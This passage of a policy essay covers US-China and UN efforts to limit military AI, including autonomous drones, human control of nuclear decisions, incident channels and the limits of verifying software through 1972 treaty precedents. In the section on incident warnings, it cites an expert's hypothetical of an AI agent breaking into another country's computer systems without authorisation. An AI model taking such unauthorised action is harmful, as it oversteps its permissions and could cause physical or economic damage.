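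Governments therefore have until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument that may not bind anyone. Julien Thoeni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, called this a "concrete result" (The News International, *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", but she acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement, ideally before the end of 2026 (Africanews, *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'*, 2026).

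Løvold blames Washington as well as Moscow, but diplomats told the Guardian that the Russian delegation stalled on purpose while the Americans looked for a statement everyone could accept. RBC-Ukraine, which relayed the Guardian's report, adds that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. China was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were ready to, which fits its earlier proposal for a very narrow ban.

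An earlier meeting in September may have mattered more. According to RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing a draft and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike. That rule could have covered autonomous weapons as well as decision-support systems such as Maven, which armies already use every day.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons can negotiate one outside the Geneva talks, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the Geneva talks that a treaty can take as little as 15 months. But the United States, China and Russia never joined either the landmine or the cluster munitions treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might change what other countries think is acceptable, but it wouldn't directly limit those three militaries.

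The outcome in Geneva is weak evidence that rivals can't agree, because any one of 128 countries can block a rule there. Two governments talking privately have an easier task.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI risks (The Diplomat, 2024). Later that year, on 16 November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise probably required little of either leader, since neither wanted to give that decision to a machine. It also covers only the decision itself, so a president who decided in six minutes, based on a false warning from an AI system, would still be keeping it.

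Stokes (2025), an Asia specialist at the Center for a New American Security, pointed out that Britain and France have made similar statements. He wanted Trump and Xi to extend the agreement to other nuclear powers and to work out how to implement and verify it.

Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes plans for the two governments to hold their first AI talks under the Trump administration in September 2026. Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. (Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not AI far more capable than people.)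 In the Chinese account, Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", because it led China by at least a year.

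Trump sounded different after meeting Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November. He announced that they would create "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

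That would be the first agreement between the two countries on military AI beyond nuclear weapons, but so far the only evidence for it is the American account. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said AI should always remain under human control, which China has long said about AI in general.

Even if Xi agreed to what Bessent described, the promise would allow a great deal. It does not define "major", and it covers the launch of an operation, not each attack within it. A general could satisfy the requirement for human involvement by ordering an offensive, then release a thousand drones that choose their own targets.

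It isn't clear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, and he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but by the start of December there appeared to be no public record of a separate session.

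Russia has agreed to less. When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met together for the first time, in Shenzhen, they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to KJZZ.

### Why software is hard to verify

Suppose countries A and B promise that their armed drones will never attack without a person's approval. Inspectors from A visit a factory in B, pick a drone at random and watch it find a target and wait. They still don't know much:

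- B can load different software the next morning, on every drone at once.
- A log can record that somebody pressed "approve", but not whether that person looked at the target.
- To find out what else the software can do, A would have to read the code, and that could teach A how to jam the drone.

B has the same problem with A. An honest government may refuse inspections for the same reason as a dishonest one, so a refusal is weak evidence of dishonesty.

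Verification doesn't have to catch every violation. Paul Nitze, a veteran American arms negotiator, thought it was good enough if it revealed any militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit. A missile silo takes months to build, which leaves time to respond, but a software update may take only hours.

But the other side can update its software too. If A has already tested a version that works without approval, it can switch soon after it learns that B has cheated, so B's advantage may last only days or weeks. A government could therefore sensibly accept a limit on software that is easy to break and hard to verify, provided it would notice violations once fighting began.

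### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check a military's conduct by examining the wreckage of its weapons, as Ukrainian investigators did with Russia's Molniya drones. They can do this only after an attack, once someone has recovered the parts, and an army can make it harder by encrypting its computers.

Of the possible measures, a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents is the closest to being put in place. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely reason for a notice would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country without authorisation. Each government would first have to require its companies to report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution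 expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Neither government could be sure that the other was reporting everything. But the victim of a cyberattack often discovers it anyway, and then knows whether a warning came. Honest warnings could also help the country that sends them. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, Washington would want Beijing to believe that it was an accident, and Beijing would be more likely to do so if Washington's earlier warnings had been honest.

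To agree on limits, the two countries need to mean the same thing by their words. Experts from Brookings and Tsinghua University have held unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019. They found that they needed two parallel lists of definitions, one American and one Chinese, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. If one side takes "human control" to mean approving each shot and the other takes it to mean approving the mission, both could keep the same promise and do different things. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, a September 2026 paper by an American and a Chinese author, discusses steps the two governments could take on acceptable military uses.

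Governments can also compare how they test their weapons without revealing the weapons themselves. A PLA officer could explain how many trials a targeting system must pass and who can stop its approval. The Americans would have to take some of this on trust, but a detailed procedure is harder to fake than a general promise, and they could ask the same questions again a year later.

Large computing sites are the easiest to see. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, in buildings that satellites can photograph and that use as much electricity as a city. But inspectors can't tell who is using a building just by seeing it. Chinese organisations had been able to rent computing power in overseas data centres before the United States restricted Chinese access to advanced chips there in November 2026. Inspectors would also learn almost nothing about drones by counting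 data centres, because a drone's guidance software runs on a small computer on board.

### Three agreements from 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union made three arms control agreements in 1972 that worked in very different ways.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to defend only two areas each against missiles, and from 1974 only one. Each side monitored the other by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with this monitoring. In 1983 American intelligence found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in a place where the treaty didn't allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, after giving six months' notice, because it wanted defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran.

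The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale. A laboratory that grows anthrax for a weapon looks much like one that makes vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the truth, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow didn't admit what had happened until 1992.

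The third agreement, on incidents at sea, set rules for how the two navies behaved near each other but did not limit weapons. It barred them, for example, from aiming guns or missiles at each other's ships in mock attacks. It needed no inspectors because each crew could see what the other was doing. The navies met regularly to discuss complaints, and dangerous encounters became less common.

Visibility explains much of the difference, but self-interest also played a part. Both governments saw little to gain from cheating on the missile treaty, because each expected that the other could overwhelm any defence by building more missiles. The Soviet officials who ran the germ programme, by contrast, thought it gained them a weapon.

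A ban on autonomous drones would have the weaknesses of the biological convention, because the forbidden software is easy to hide and useful to have. A limit on giant computing sites would be more like the missile treaty, although the United States and China are less likely to agree that more computing power would gain them little. Rules about conduct would be closest to the missile treaty. Warships and drones from both countries already meet in the western Pacific, and CNAS (2022) warned that shipboard defences there, unlike nuclear forces, don't require a human decision. The two navies could agree on distances at which these defences stay off automatic. Each could see whether the other's ships and drones kept those distances, but not always whether their defences were on automatic.

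The missile treaty also shows how a third country can lead two rivals to abandon a limit they have kept. Washington and Beijing could both decide to restrict autonomous drones, then change their minds after watching Russia and Ukraine use them.

### Whether talks would bind only one side

Sceptics argue that the same terms would constrain the United States more than China, because nobody outside the Party can make a Chinese commander follow them. Their strongest precedent is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which continued in secret after the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons.

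Trump has also argued from the position that the United States is ahead, saying in September, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. He also thought the modest results of that month's summit might be about as much as the relationship allows. Chinese officials also have reasons for doubt. The United States tightened its chip restrictions in the week of the Shenzhen summit, where Trump promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026).

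How much this matters depends on what the United States would lose if it kept a promise and China did not:

| Promise | What the other side can check | American loss if China cheats |
|---|---|---|
| People decide on the use of nuclear weapons | Almost nothing | Very little, since Washington wants that rule for itself anyway |
| Warnings about serious AI accidents | Whether a warning came before an accident became known | Whatever the United States revealed in its own warnings |
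| Comparing how each side tests its systems | How detailed and consistent the answers are | Possibly some useful knowledge about reliability |
| Keeping automated ship defences off near the other side's forces | Some behaviour, from nearby ships | Possibly a ship, in a surprise attack |
| No drone attacks without a person's approval | Wreckage and conduct, once a war starts | Some effectiveness under jamming |
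| A cap on large computing sites | Size and power use, but not who uses them | Possibly its lead in AI |

The sceptics are mostly right about the last row, where a violation could do lasting harm and the checks have a serious gap, but mostly wrong about the first three, which would be worth having even if China cooperated poorly. People in both countries also fear losing control. CNAS (2021) noted that Chinese scholars worry about a battlefield "singularity" and Americans about "hyperwar", which both mean fighting too fast for people to control.

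The ban on unapproved drone attacks is the hardest case. In the hypothetical example above, an army that let drones choose their own targets after losing contact with their operators hit about 14% more correct targets. If China secretly broke the ban, the United States would be at that disadvantage from the start of the war until it noticed and changed its own software. A week's delay might be tolerable in a long war, but it could be decisive in a war that lasted only a week. To switch quickly, the United States would need to have tested the less restricted software in advance, and if China learned of those tests, it might conclude that the United States was preparing to cheat.
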